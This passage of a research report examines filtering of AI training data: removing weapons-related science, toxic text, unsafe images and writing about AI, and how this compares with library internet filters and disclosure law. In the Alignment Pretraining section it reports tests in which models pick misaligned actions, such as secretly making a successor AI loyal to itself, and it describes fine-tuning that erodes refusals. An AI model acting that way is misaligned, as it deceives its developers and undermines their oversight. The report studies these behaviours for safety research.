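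Developers could test for such losses with an ablation that reports each subject separately. MMLU's questions on human sexuality would be a start, but Glarou and Jaggi left them out of their medical, biology and general groups because the subject is related to health but isn't part of the medicine they were trying to remove. A useful test would need many more questions, including some on the narrow topics that a word list is likely to remove entirely. It would also have to check the models' written answers for confident mistakes.

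## Does removing harmful text make a model safer or better aligned?

In experiments so far, removing text about dangerous science has reduced models' knowledge of it, with little measured loss in other subjects. Removing toxic text, or text about machines that turn against people, has had weaker and less consistent effects on models' behavior. In two of the experiments below, adding text improved a model's behavior more than removing text did.

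People who favor removal argue that it is hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has been trained. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, but it tends to leave the knowledge in place, and later training can bring the answers back. A model that was never trained on the relevant papers doesn't have that knowledge to recover. This argument depends on being able to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. If the same papers cover dangerous virology and ordinary medicine, a filter will remove both.

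The opposing view is that a model has to learn what harmful text is before it can avoid writing it. Developers can then use post-training to steer the model away from a pattern it already represents clearly. This argument depends on reliable post-training, because a model trained on more abuse will write more of it if post-training doesn't prevent it. Longpre and colleagues found some support for both views, since toxicity filtering made their models less toxic but worse at recognizing toxicity.

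### Filtering out dangerous science

*Deep Ignorance* tested the case for removal on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their full filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Any document in the corpus with fewer than two of these terms stayed in without further checks. About 92% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining passed in this way, as did 91% of those in a shorter final phase that used more specialized text.
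2. A small classifier judged the rest. It had learned from 198,184 documents, including dangerous and ordinary biology texts that experts had labeled.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

For one model, the researchers filtered the training text with the word list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. For another, they added the classifier in the final phase, which cut removals there to 4.96%. The classifier therefore kept nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have discarded. If it was right about them, discarding them would have been a mistake, even though this list required two matching terms and C4's required only one.

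The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version that hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

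On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, though not as far as those of models with a post-training safeguard that disrupts the processing of dangerous text. But later training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid that safeguard, while leaving the filtered models' scores unchanged.

Filtering had only minor effects on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, but the paper's finding of no net loss applies only to subjects outside biology. The researchers scored high-school and college biology separately, as knowledge a model should keep, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the target. A model would be most likely to lose useful knowledge in those two subjects, since the filters removed many virology and public-health papers.

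Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of detecting such text, from matching names on a list to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On test documents, Sonnet scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and a much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model.

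They also had Sonnet check what the small model flagged, which should have reduced mistakes. But the language model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. This is probably because Claude had written the test documents as answers to exam questions, which differ from real web pages. A filter's accuracy on such documents is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a corpus.

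With the small classifier alone, the score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Chen and colleagues calculate the loss as a share of what the model knew beyond guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

About two-thirds of the measurable hazardous knowledge remained after filtering. Scores on MMLU, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too erratic to interpret. When the researchers set the filter to remove more text, scores in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. Sparing those subjects probably limited how much hazardous knowledge the filter could remove. The post gives the model's size only as "medium" and does not state how much text the filter removed.

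These results support the claim that a model can't misuse what it never learned. The one large exception is information that a user or a search tool supplies, which a filtered model can still use. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends filtering as one safeguard among several.

Some companies already filter for this reason. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for its open-weights model. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big developers are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, by contrast, leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

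Filtering also withholds knowledge from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason and describes an alternative developed with the company AE Studio. When the model trains on virology papers, only one removable part learns from them and the rest stays fixed. A developer can later delete that part or leave it in for a trusted laboratory. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the part worked about as well as filtering out the text. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

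### Filtering out unsafe pictures

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a similar experiment on image generators. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe. An automatic classifier labelled pictures as unsafe if they fell into any of nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. Each trained model then produced 10,000 pictures, 90% of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content.

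| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped, but the model still produced many unsafe pictures even when its training data contained none. It could apparently combine harmless elements into a harmful scene. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe regardless of how much unsafe material the model was trained on, so filtering made no difference to people who weren't asking for such pictures.

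Unsafe output depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures in the collection, not their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million.

Friedrich and colleagues then tried a stricter filter, which kept a picture only if four different classifiers all classified it as safe. It discarded another 14.7% of the collection and lowered unsafe output from 16.6% to 13.6%. At least two of the three additional classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the collection as unsafe. By that standard, about 14 of every 15 pictures the stricter filter discarded were acceptable.

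Filtering did not systematically lower scores on standard measures of picture quality. However, the main measures used captions of everyday scenes, so their averages would not reveal that a model had become worse at drawing, say, a breastfeeding mother or a surgical diagram.

Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, which a model must be trained on to draw accurately. It had no consistent effect on hate or self-harm, where the harm often lies in what a scene means. Further training on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures reduced the benefit. Unsafe output from the model that had been trained on no unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the others, but by a smaller margin.

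### Adding toxic text on purpose

The strongest evidence for keeping harmful text comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained versions of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Across these versions, they kept the amount of C4 the same and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

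Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity roughly corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as follows, where *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with a length of one:

entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over every other concept *j*

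A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means that its direction is the same as another concept's. Overlap makes a model hard to correct. For example, if the directions for toxicity and human anatomy overlapped, pushing the model away from insults would also push it away from medicine.

Li and colleagues first trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. The patterns they made rare became more entangled than the rest. As they added more examples of those patterns, the entanglement fell to about the same level as the others. They inferred that training on a filtered corpus, with few toxic examples, might leave toxicity entangled with unrelated concepts.

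The Olmo models fitted this prediction. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each model's individual components. On average, the classifiers were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on C4 alone. The 4chan model also had more components whose classifiers were especially accurate, which matters more because those are the components a developer would adjust.

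The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activity of 30 components away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

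| Treatment | ToxiGen test: C4 only | ToxiGen test: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts test: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts test: 10% 4chan | Prediction loss: C4 only | Prediction loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instructions | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
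| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic. The benefit was greatest at about 10% 4chan data and shrank when the researchers added more.

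However, strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity. It is fairer to compare treatments that result in similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). The results for preference training are more convincing, because toxicity fell sharply on both tests with almost no increase in loss.

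The scores came from Google's Perspective service, which Sap and colleagues found to overrate the toxicity of African American Language. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from the model avoiding certain vocabulary rather than abuse.

The study also concerns text that really was toxic, so it does not show what happens when a filter removes a clinic's page by mistake. But it weakens the usual excuse for such mistakes, which is that filtering makes the model less toxic. In this experiment, even correct removals made the finished model more toxic.

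### Rewriting and labeling harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject and change how the text presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared this with removal in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and when two classifiers disagreed they took the higher score, so as to miss as little unsafe text as possible. They then treated the text according to its score:

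- They kept text that scored 0.
- A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 in an educational style that explained why it was sensitive.
- A language model turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It also turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.
- In a further experiment, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text, so that the model would learn to associate such text with a warning.

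All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterward, they all refused nearly every harmful request in the tests. Differences appeared only after further training on school mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are harmless. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this training.

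| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Markers also added | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that "Safety is not about censorship." They explain the 43.8% by arguing that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

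The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is weaker evidence than the later decreases because it is only five percentage points and came from an extreme filter, which removed everything with even the lowest level of risk. The experiment did not test the kind of filter most developers use, which removes only the worst text. The gains from the added text are larger, but some of them may come simply from showing the model many more refusals. Timing did matter. When the researchers introduced the markers only in post-training, the models complied with about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times the rate for markers in pretraining.

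Other work on labeling gives similar but less clear results. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* cites a 2023 experiment on models with about 100 million parameters, in which using human preferences during pretraining reduced toxicity more than using them afterward. Li and colleagues tested two older methods that attach a toxicity label to each piece of training text. These cut the toxicity score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

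Models trained with the rewritten text did about as well on standard tests as those trained on the original. The paper's introduction mentions that the rewritten text made models modestly less helpful because they refused harmless requests, but its results section reports no such effect on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

Standard tests would also miss some of what rewriting removes. One of the paper's examples starts with an archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, the picture shows three Black victims, one lying on the ground and the others still hanging, and Americans bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent gently tells a child about lynching and racism. The part the paper prints leaves out the city, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs.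 It also adds trees, which the caption does not mention. A model could learn from it that lynching was wrong, but not what happened in Duluth. The method therefore carries the same risk for historical writing as PleIAs's rewriting of old books and newspapers, whereas a marker would have left the caption intact.

### Filtering out writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* examines whether models learn to misbehave from text about AI systems that misbehave. Web text includes many stories about hostile machines, along with research papers on how AI might deceive people. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model might imitate the behavior described in that text.

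The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the writing about AI. To remove that writing, they used a blocklist that caught any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or a combination of words such as "robot" and "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, as mentioned earlier, and 7.88% of the data in a shorter final phase. The researchers replaced what they removed by repeating some of the remaining text.

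For other models, they left the corpus unfiltered and added machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. These included imitation news articles, research papers and film summaries. In one set of documents, an AI faced an important decision and behaved well, often after considering and rejecting a harmful option. In the other, the AI chose the harmful option.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with help from Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers intend. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks.

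The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after post-training, when the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
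| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Writing about AI removed and well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering alone helped, which shows that removing text can affect behavior as well as knowledge. But adding good examples helped much more. With those examples in the corpus, filtering reduced misaligned choices by only five more percentage points on the article questions, and by about two points after post-training. When the researchers added the examples only at the very end of pretraining, the unfiltered model did slightly better than the filtered one.

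The paper therefore judged the benefits of filtering "not commensurate with the complexity of large-scale data filtering" and the risk of losing useful text. The blocklist shows that this risk is real. The researchers designed it to catch all 230 of their sample documents about hostile machines and similar beings while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. The documents it caught included a news report on a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, an essay warning developers against six harmful uses of AI, and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. A developer would presumably want a model to learn from writing like the first two. The word "transformer", the name of the standard design for language models, was enough by itself to flag a document, so the blocklist probably removed pages about electrical equipment too.

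The filtered model's results on a personality test suggest why removing harmful text has limits. Its answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored worse on traits such as narcissism. Filtering had removed bad examples without adding good ones, and the researchers think the model had little idea of how an AI system should behave.

More surprisingly, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but afterward made fewer than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding about toxic text, and the paper suggests the same explanation. This result held only when the model read the documents throughout pretraining. Models that read them only near the end still chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time after post-training.

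Neither filtering nor adding documents reduced general ability much. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the one trained with added documents about well-behaved AI. Since the researchers trained each model only once, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The large improvement from good examples also calls for caution. The textbook questions were new to the models, but they had the same format as the added documents and concerned the same kinds of dilemmas. When the researchers tried more general stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the models improved much less. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is easier than behaving well during a long task. And the added documents did not prevent a known problem in which later training on bad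 advice, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

### Knowledge, behavior and model size

The experiments disagree less once they are sorted by what they measured.

| Work | What it measured | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Knowledge of biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Knowledge related to weapons | "Medium" |
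| Anthropic | Prediction of text on four specialist subjects | 50 million to 5 billion |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Unsafe pictures | 1.2 and 3.6 billion |
| Li and colleagues | Toxic writing | 1 billion |
| Maini and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | 1.7 billion |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Choices between good and bad actions | 6.9 billion |

*Deep Ignorance* offers a hypothesis to explain the difference. Scientific knowledge is precise and appears in only a small share of the training documents, so a model can't easily learn it once those documents are removed. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model can put an insult together from ordinary words, just as an image generator can build a violent scene from harmless pictures. This distinction doesn't always hold, since filtering out writing about AI produced a 14-point improvement.

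All the models with stated sizes are small by current standards. In tests of knowledge, filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text had a greater effect as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's tests showed a similar trend up to 5 billion. There is almost no evidence about whether size changes the effect of filtering on behavior. Friedrich and colleagues found that tripling the size of their image generator made little difference, but nobody has repeated the experiments on toxic text or well-behaved AI with a model as large as those that companies sell.

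None of the language-model experiments removed sexual content on its own, so they do not directly test sexual-content filters, which cause the most trouble for health writing. The nearest evidence is from image generators, where filtering reduced nudity and sexual content more reliably than hate. This is a reason to filter explicit pictures when developing an image generator, but a much weaker reason to discard every page that contains the word "sex" when developing a chatbot.

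## Which library remedies can be applied to training data?

Librarians could switch a filter off, choose a milder setting, exempt whole categories of pages, or ask the vendor to correct a mistake. Developers can take similar steps while they are building a corpus. After training it is usually too late, because restoring a page to a finished model is harder than unblocking a website.

### How far the comparison holds

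A library filter blocks a page without deleting it. The patron sees a denial screen and can open the page at home, ask a librarian or look for a similar page. When a training filter removes a page, people who use the model get no notice, and the developer can restore the text only by training the model again. A little extra training may not be enough, as Rathi and Radford found with medical papers.

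Even with a denial screen, a patron learns very little about what was blocked. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act in *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc.* (2003), Justice Stevens objected that a patron "is unlikely to know what is being hidden" and so can't judge whether to ask for it. He compared the law to a rule that libraries keep much of their collection in unmarked, locked rooms. His objection applies more strongly to training data, because users don't even learn that a page is missing.

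In other ways, removing a page from a corpus does less harm than blocking it in a library. A patron may need one particular page, such as a clinic's list of services, while a model can learn most facts from any of the pages that repeat them. Many chatbots can also search the web as they answer, so users may still get information from a page that a training filter removed. Search is only a partial substitute, because a model can't learn to understand a dialect through search, and search engines have their own filters.

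Nobody has a right to have a page included. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that libraries need not offer material just because the Constitution protects it, and that they provide internet access to serve patrons, not to give web publishers an audience. The trial court had distinguished books, which librarians choose one by one, from websites, which they mostly never look at, but Rehnquist thought the difference had no legal importance. A developer's corpus resembles a library's internet access in this respect, since it contains whatever the filters left. Private developers have even more freedom than public libraries because the First Amendment restricts governments.

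### Switching the filter off

The Act lets a library disable its filter "for bona fide research or other lawful purposes." The E-rate discount program allows this only for adults, while the grant program allows it for anyone. All six justices who voted to uphold the law relied on this provision to some extent. Rehnquist wrote that the ease of disabling the filter would remove any constitutional problem raised by wrongly blocked pages. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that patrons would not have to explain their requests.

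The trial court had worried that some patrons would be too embarrassed to ask a librarian to unblock a site. Rehnquist answered that the Constitution does not guarantee access to information without any risk of embarrassment. Justice Breyer thought that asking was no harder than requesting a book from closed stacks or another library. Justice Kennedy added the condition that the librarian must act "without significant delay." He wrote that if a library could not do that, its patrons could separately challenge how the law was applied there.

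Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, doubted that unblocking would be so easy. Under the law, a library "may" disable the filter but does not have to, and the Federal Communications Commission had declined to set rules on when libraries should do so. The trial court had also written that unblocking could take days and might be impossible at small branches, although Kennedy did not consider that a specific finding.

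Souter's doubts seem to have been justified. According to the American Library Association's guidance *Internet Filtering*, last amended in June 2025, libraries often fail to switch filters off for adults who ask. Some are unwilling, and others can't because another organization runs their computer systems or because staff are unsure what the law protects. Patrons also have to identify themselves and reveal what they want to read, which can discourage questions about personal or controversial subjects. The association doesn't recommend filters, but it advises libraries that have them to unblock pages as quickly as possible and respect patrons' privacy. It gives no figures on how often requests fail.

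A language model trained on filtered data could not meet Kennedy's condition, because a user's request cannot restore text that was removed before training. A developer could train one model with the filter and another without it, but this would roughly double the cost of training. Anthropic's method of confining sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the model would be a cheaper way to serve trusted users, but it is still experimental.

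Labeling pages instead of deleting them is a more practical counterpart. OSCAR and GlotCC let developers who use the datasets decide whether to keep pages labeled as coming from adult sites, and C4's two versions offer a similar choice. Developers still make this choice, not the people who eventually use the model, but a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken deletion because developers can ignore it.

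A developer can also leave the labels in during training, as Maini and colleagues did with their markers for unsafe text. Their results suggest that this can make a model safer without removing the text. A developer still has to delete material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

### Milder settings and exceptions

The JAMA study showed that libraries lost little protection against pornography by choosing a mild filter setting. Developers who filter training data for toxicity may lose more, because the mildest threshold that Longpre and colleagues tried did not reduce the model's toxic output at all. The first study measured blocked pages and the second measured what a model wrote, but together they suggest that developers can't copy the libraries' choice and expect the same result.

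A developer can set a different threshold for each subject instead. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability *p* that a page is pornographic. Let *K* be the harm from keeping a pornographic page and *R* the harm from removing a benign one. Removing the page is the better choice when:

*p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently, *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *K*)

If losing a benign page and keeping a pornographic one are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a developer thinks that losing a benign page about contraception is nine times as harmful as keeping a pornographic page, the threshold for pages about contraception should be 0.9. For celebrity gossip, the developer might think that keeping a pornographic page is three times as harmful as losing a benign one, which gives a threshold of 0.25.

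The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, and for pages about sexual health they probably aren't. A classifier that reacts to anatomical words might give a score of 0.9 to many of these pages even if only one in ten of them is pornographic. Before choosing a threshold, the developer would need to correct the scores using human labels for a sample of health pages at each score.

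Beam's and CuraWeb's developers already treat mathematics, code and science differently from other subjects. No developer described earlier in this report says it does the same for sexual health. Much the same method would apply, although a program that sorts pages by subject could put some health pages under "Adult" before any special threshold applied.

Rehnquist noted that a library could use vendors' exceptions to stop its software from blocking pages in categories such as "Education," "History" and "Medical." But an exception helps only if the vendor has put the page in the exempt category, so N2H2's exceptions did not prevent its many mistakes in Edelman's test.

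A developer could avoid that problem by exempting named sites, such as those of health agencies and medical schools. This would protect a government page about herpes, but probably not a support group's forum or a small charity's advice on sex after cancer treatment. Admitting only approved sites would also be a mistake. Rehnquist warned that a library that did this would exclude "an enormous amount of valuable information" that it had no time to review. An approved list is more useful alongside an ordinary filter, to keep pages that the filter would otherwise remove.

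Old books are easy to exempt because they usually come as a separate collection, so PleIAs could design a classifier and lenient thresholds for them. African American Language is much harder to exempt because it is scattered across the web and the usual dialect detector is unreliable. An exception based on the detector's scores would let through many lists of rappers' names and search terms and miss much of the writing it was meant to protect.

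### Correcting mistakes after a complaint

Anyone could ask a library filter's vendor to unblock a site. Edelman's work for the trial tested, on an unusually large scale, whether vendors corrected known mistakes. He submitted his list of 6,777 blocked pages in October 2001 and published part of his findings on a site called *Sites Blocked by Internet Filtering Programs*. In February and March 2002, he updated three of the four products and tried every page again (Edelman, 2002, *Supplemental Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman*). He could not retest the fourth, SmartFilter, because his subscription had expired.

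The last column of the table, calculated from his totals, shows pages on the list that a product blocked in 2002 but not in 2001.

| Filter | Pages blocked in 2001 | Still blocked in 2002 | Share still blocked | Newly blocked in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurfControl | 1,942 | 139 | 7% | 637 |
| N2H2 | 4,895 | 2,697 | 55% | 471 |
| Websense | 2,150 | 1,640 | 76% | 61 |

SurfControl had unblocked about 93% of its pages, so a vendor could correct thousands of mistakes within five months. N2H2 and Websense still blocked most of theirs. Some of those pages may have fitted the vendors' own definitions, but this doesn't explain much of the difference. Of the pages Joseph Janes's reviewers had judged suitable for a library, SurfControl still blocked 6%, N2H2 51% and Websense 77%.

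SurfControl had also started blocking 637 other pages on the same list. Counting these, its total fell by 60%, from 1,942 to 776. Edelman does not explain the new blocks, but they suggest that SurfControl had corrected individual entries without fixing the cause of the mistakes.

Complaints are even less likely to correct a training filter than a library filter, because the writer of a removed page and the model's users usually don't know it was removed. Someone who suspects a mistake can search a public corpus such as C4 for the page, but most companies don't publish their corpora. Even a successful complaint would help only models trained afterward.

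Corrections can still be worthwhile when many developers use the same list. If Fabrice Prigent removes a wrongly listed clinic from the UT1 blocklist, every corpus that uses a later version of the list can include the clinic's pages, whereas a developer who corrects only a private copy improves one corpus. Neither correction restores the pages to existing corpora or to newer ones made from them, as GneissWeb was from FineWeb.

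Edelman searched for mistakes instead of waiting for complaints. Developers can do the same, as AliceAI's did, and they can check a sample of the pages they plan to discard before paying for any training.

### Opening the lists to inspection

Vendors of library filters encrypted their block lists, and for a time the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 threatened to make decrypting them illegal. The act banned breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, and a block list can be copyrighted as a compilation. Before the ban took effect in October 2000, the government had to decide whether to exempt any kinds of work for three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000) recommended only two exemptions, one of them for lists of websites blocked by filtering software.

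Critics of filters had told the office that they could find out what was on the lists only by breaking the encryption, and nobody contradicted them. Once they had done so, copying parts of a list to criticize it could be lawful as fair use. The office accepted that secrecy might benefit vendors, and might even make them more willing to sell filters, but no vendor had made that argument. The exemption covered only breaking the encryption. The law separately banned distributing decryption tools, which made the exemption less useful to people who could not write their own.

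The government renewed the exemption in October 2003 but excluded lists used only for computer security, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's notice that year. The exemption lapsed in 2006, when its supporters offered no new evidence and there was no sign that anyone had used it.

Researchers could also study a secret list by trying addresses to see which ones the filter blocked. Edelman's *CFP Presentation on Search Engine Omissions* (2004) describes how he and Jonathan Zittrain did this with HateFilter, a product from the Anti-Defamation League. They found many blocked sites that no longer had content matching the league's definitions, and others that no longer existed.

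This method doesn't work on a training filter, because outsiders can't submit pages to it. Publishing the list helps only when the filter uses one. The Shutterstock and UT1 lists are public, so anyone can check whether a word or address is on them. To check a classifier, people need either the program and its threshold or the text it removed.

The audits of C4 show why releasing removed text is useful, since they depended on a version of the corpus made without the word list. A developer who can't release the text could still publish counts of what the filter removed.

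*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends that anyone who releases a filter's word list also document how often the list flags text about different groups. Its own audit reports figures of this kind. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of sentences that mentioned Western Europeans and about 26% for other regions combined. Qwen3Guard flagged 83% of sentences that mentioned East Asians. Such figures can draw attention to a problem, but they don't show which flags were mistakes. They can also rest on very little text. Seven of the audit's 17 world regions had fewer than 50 sentences each, too few for its main analysis.

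A small hand-checked sample would make the figures much more useful. If people judge 400 randomly chosen removals on one subject, they can estimate the share that are benign to within about five percentage points. Doing this for 50 subjects would take 20,000 judgments, or 400 hours at the 72 seconds per judgment that N2H2 expected of its reviewers, although careful judgments would take longer.

The developer could then estimate how much benign text each subject had lost. Suppose a filter removed 10,000 pages on sexual health and kept 14,000. If 60% of the removed pages in the sample were benign and nearly all the kept pages were too, the filter removed about 6,000 of 20,000 benign pages, or 30%.

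### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template for this summary, companies describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, for example with blocklists, keywords or classifiers. They can do this without revealing trade secrets. The template does not require them to publish the lists, estimate the lists' errors or describe lawful text that they removed, such as health advice.

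The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, including how the company cleaned and filtered its data and checked it for bias. Regulators can request this documentation, but the company doesn't have to publish it. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but California has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data since January 2026. The summary must state whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. A developer could comply by writing that it filtered web pages to remove harmful and low-quality content, which is about as informative as Google's description of Gemma's data.

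Neither the European nor the Californian rules would therefore have revealed most of the mistakes described here. But both are stricter than the Children's Internet Protection Act, which does not require library filter vendors to disclose how their products classify pages. The American Library Association still complains that vendors treat this information as a trade secret.

### The case for secrecy and cheap filters

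Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. They compete partly by choosing better training data. Spammers could use the details of a filter to get past it. Releasing the removed text could also spread private information, copyrighted work and abuse. The strongest reason is that a list of the dangerous science papers a filter had removed could show someone trying to build a weapon what to read.

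These reasons apply to some kinds of information much more than others. It is hard to see how a spammer or a weapon maker would benefit from learning that a filter removed 30% of benign pages about contraception. A competitor might learn a little about the developer's methods, but no more than many companies already reveal in technical reports. Embarrassment is a more likely obstacle, because a company that published its error rates would look worse than one that published nothing. A law requiring all developers to publish their error rates would remove that disadvantage.

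The main argument for cheap filters is scale. Rehnquist argued that libraries could not sort the web item by item, so they could reasonably exclude whole categories. Developers have far more pages to sort than libraries did. Even at the speed N2H2 expected, its 12 reviewers would need about 144,000 years to review the documents that the Olmo 3 developers started with. Running a large language model on every page would be faster but too expensive.

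However, developers can use a simple filter to select pages for a closer check. C4's developers could have run a more careful classifier on only the pages that the word list matched, and restored the harmless ones, such as a leaflet containing the word "penis." *Deep Ignorance* used this two-stage design, which took little compute. The second check can't find harmful pages that the first filter missed.

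Breyer voted to uphold the library law partly because nobody had shown him a clearly better alternative to the filters of 2003. Developers now have one, at least for pages that a word list would discard. In experiments, toxicity filters have only slightly reduced models' general knowledge, so some developers may reasonably decide that the alternative isn't worth even a small extra cost. That argument is much weaker for subjects that few pages cover.

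### Would filters that read context solve the problem?

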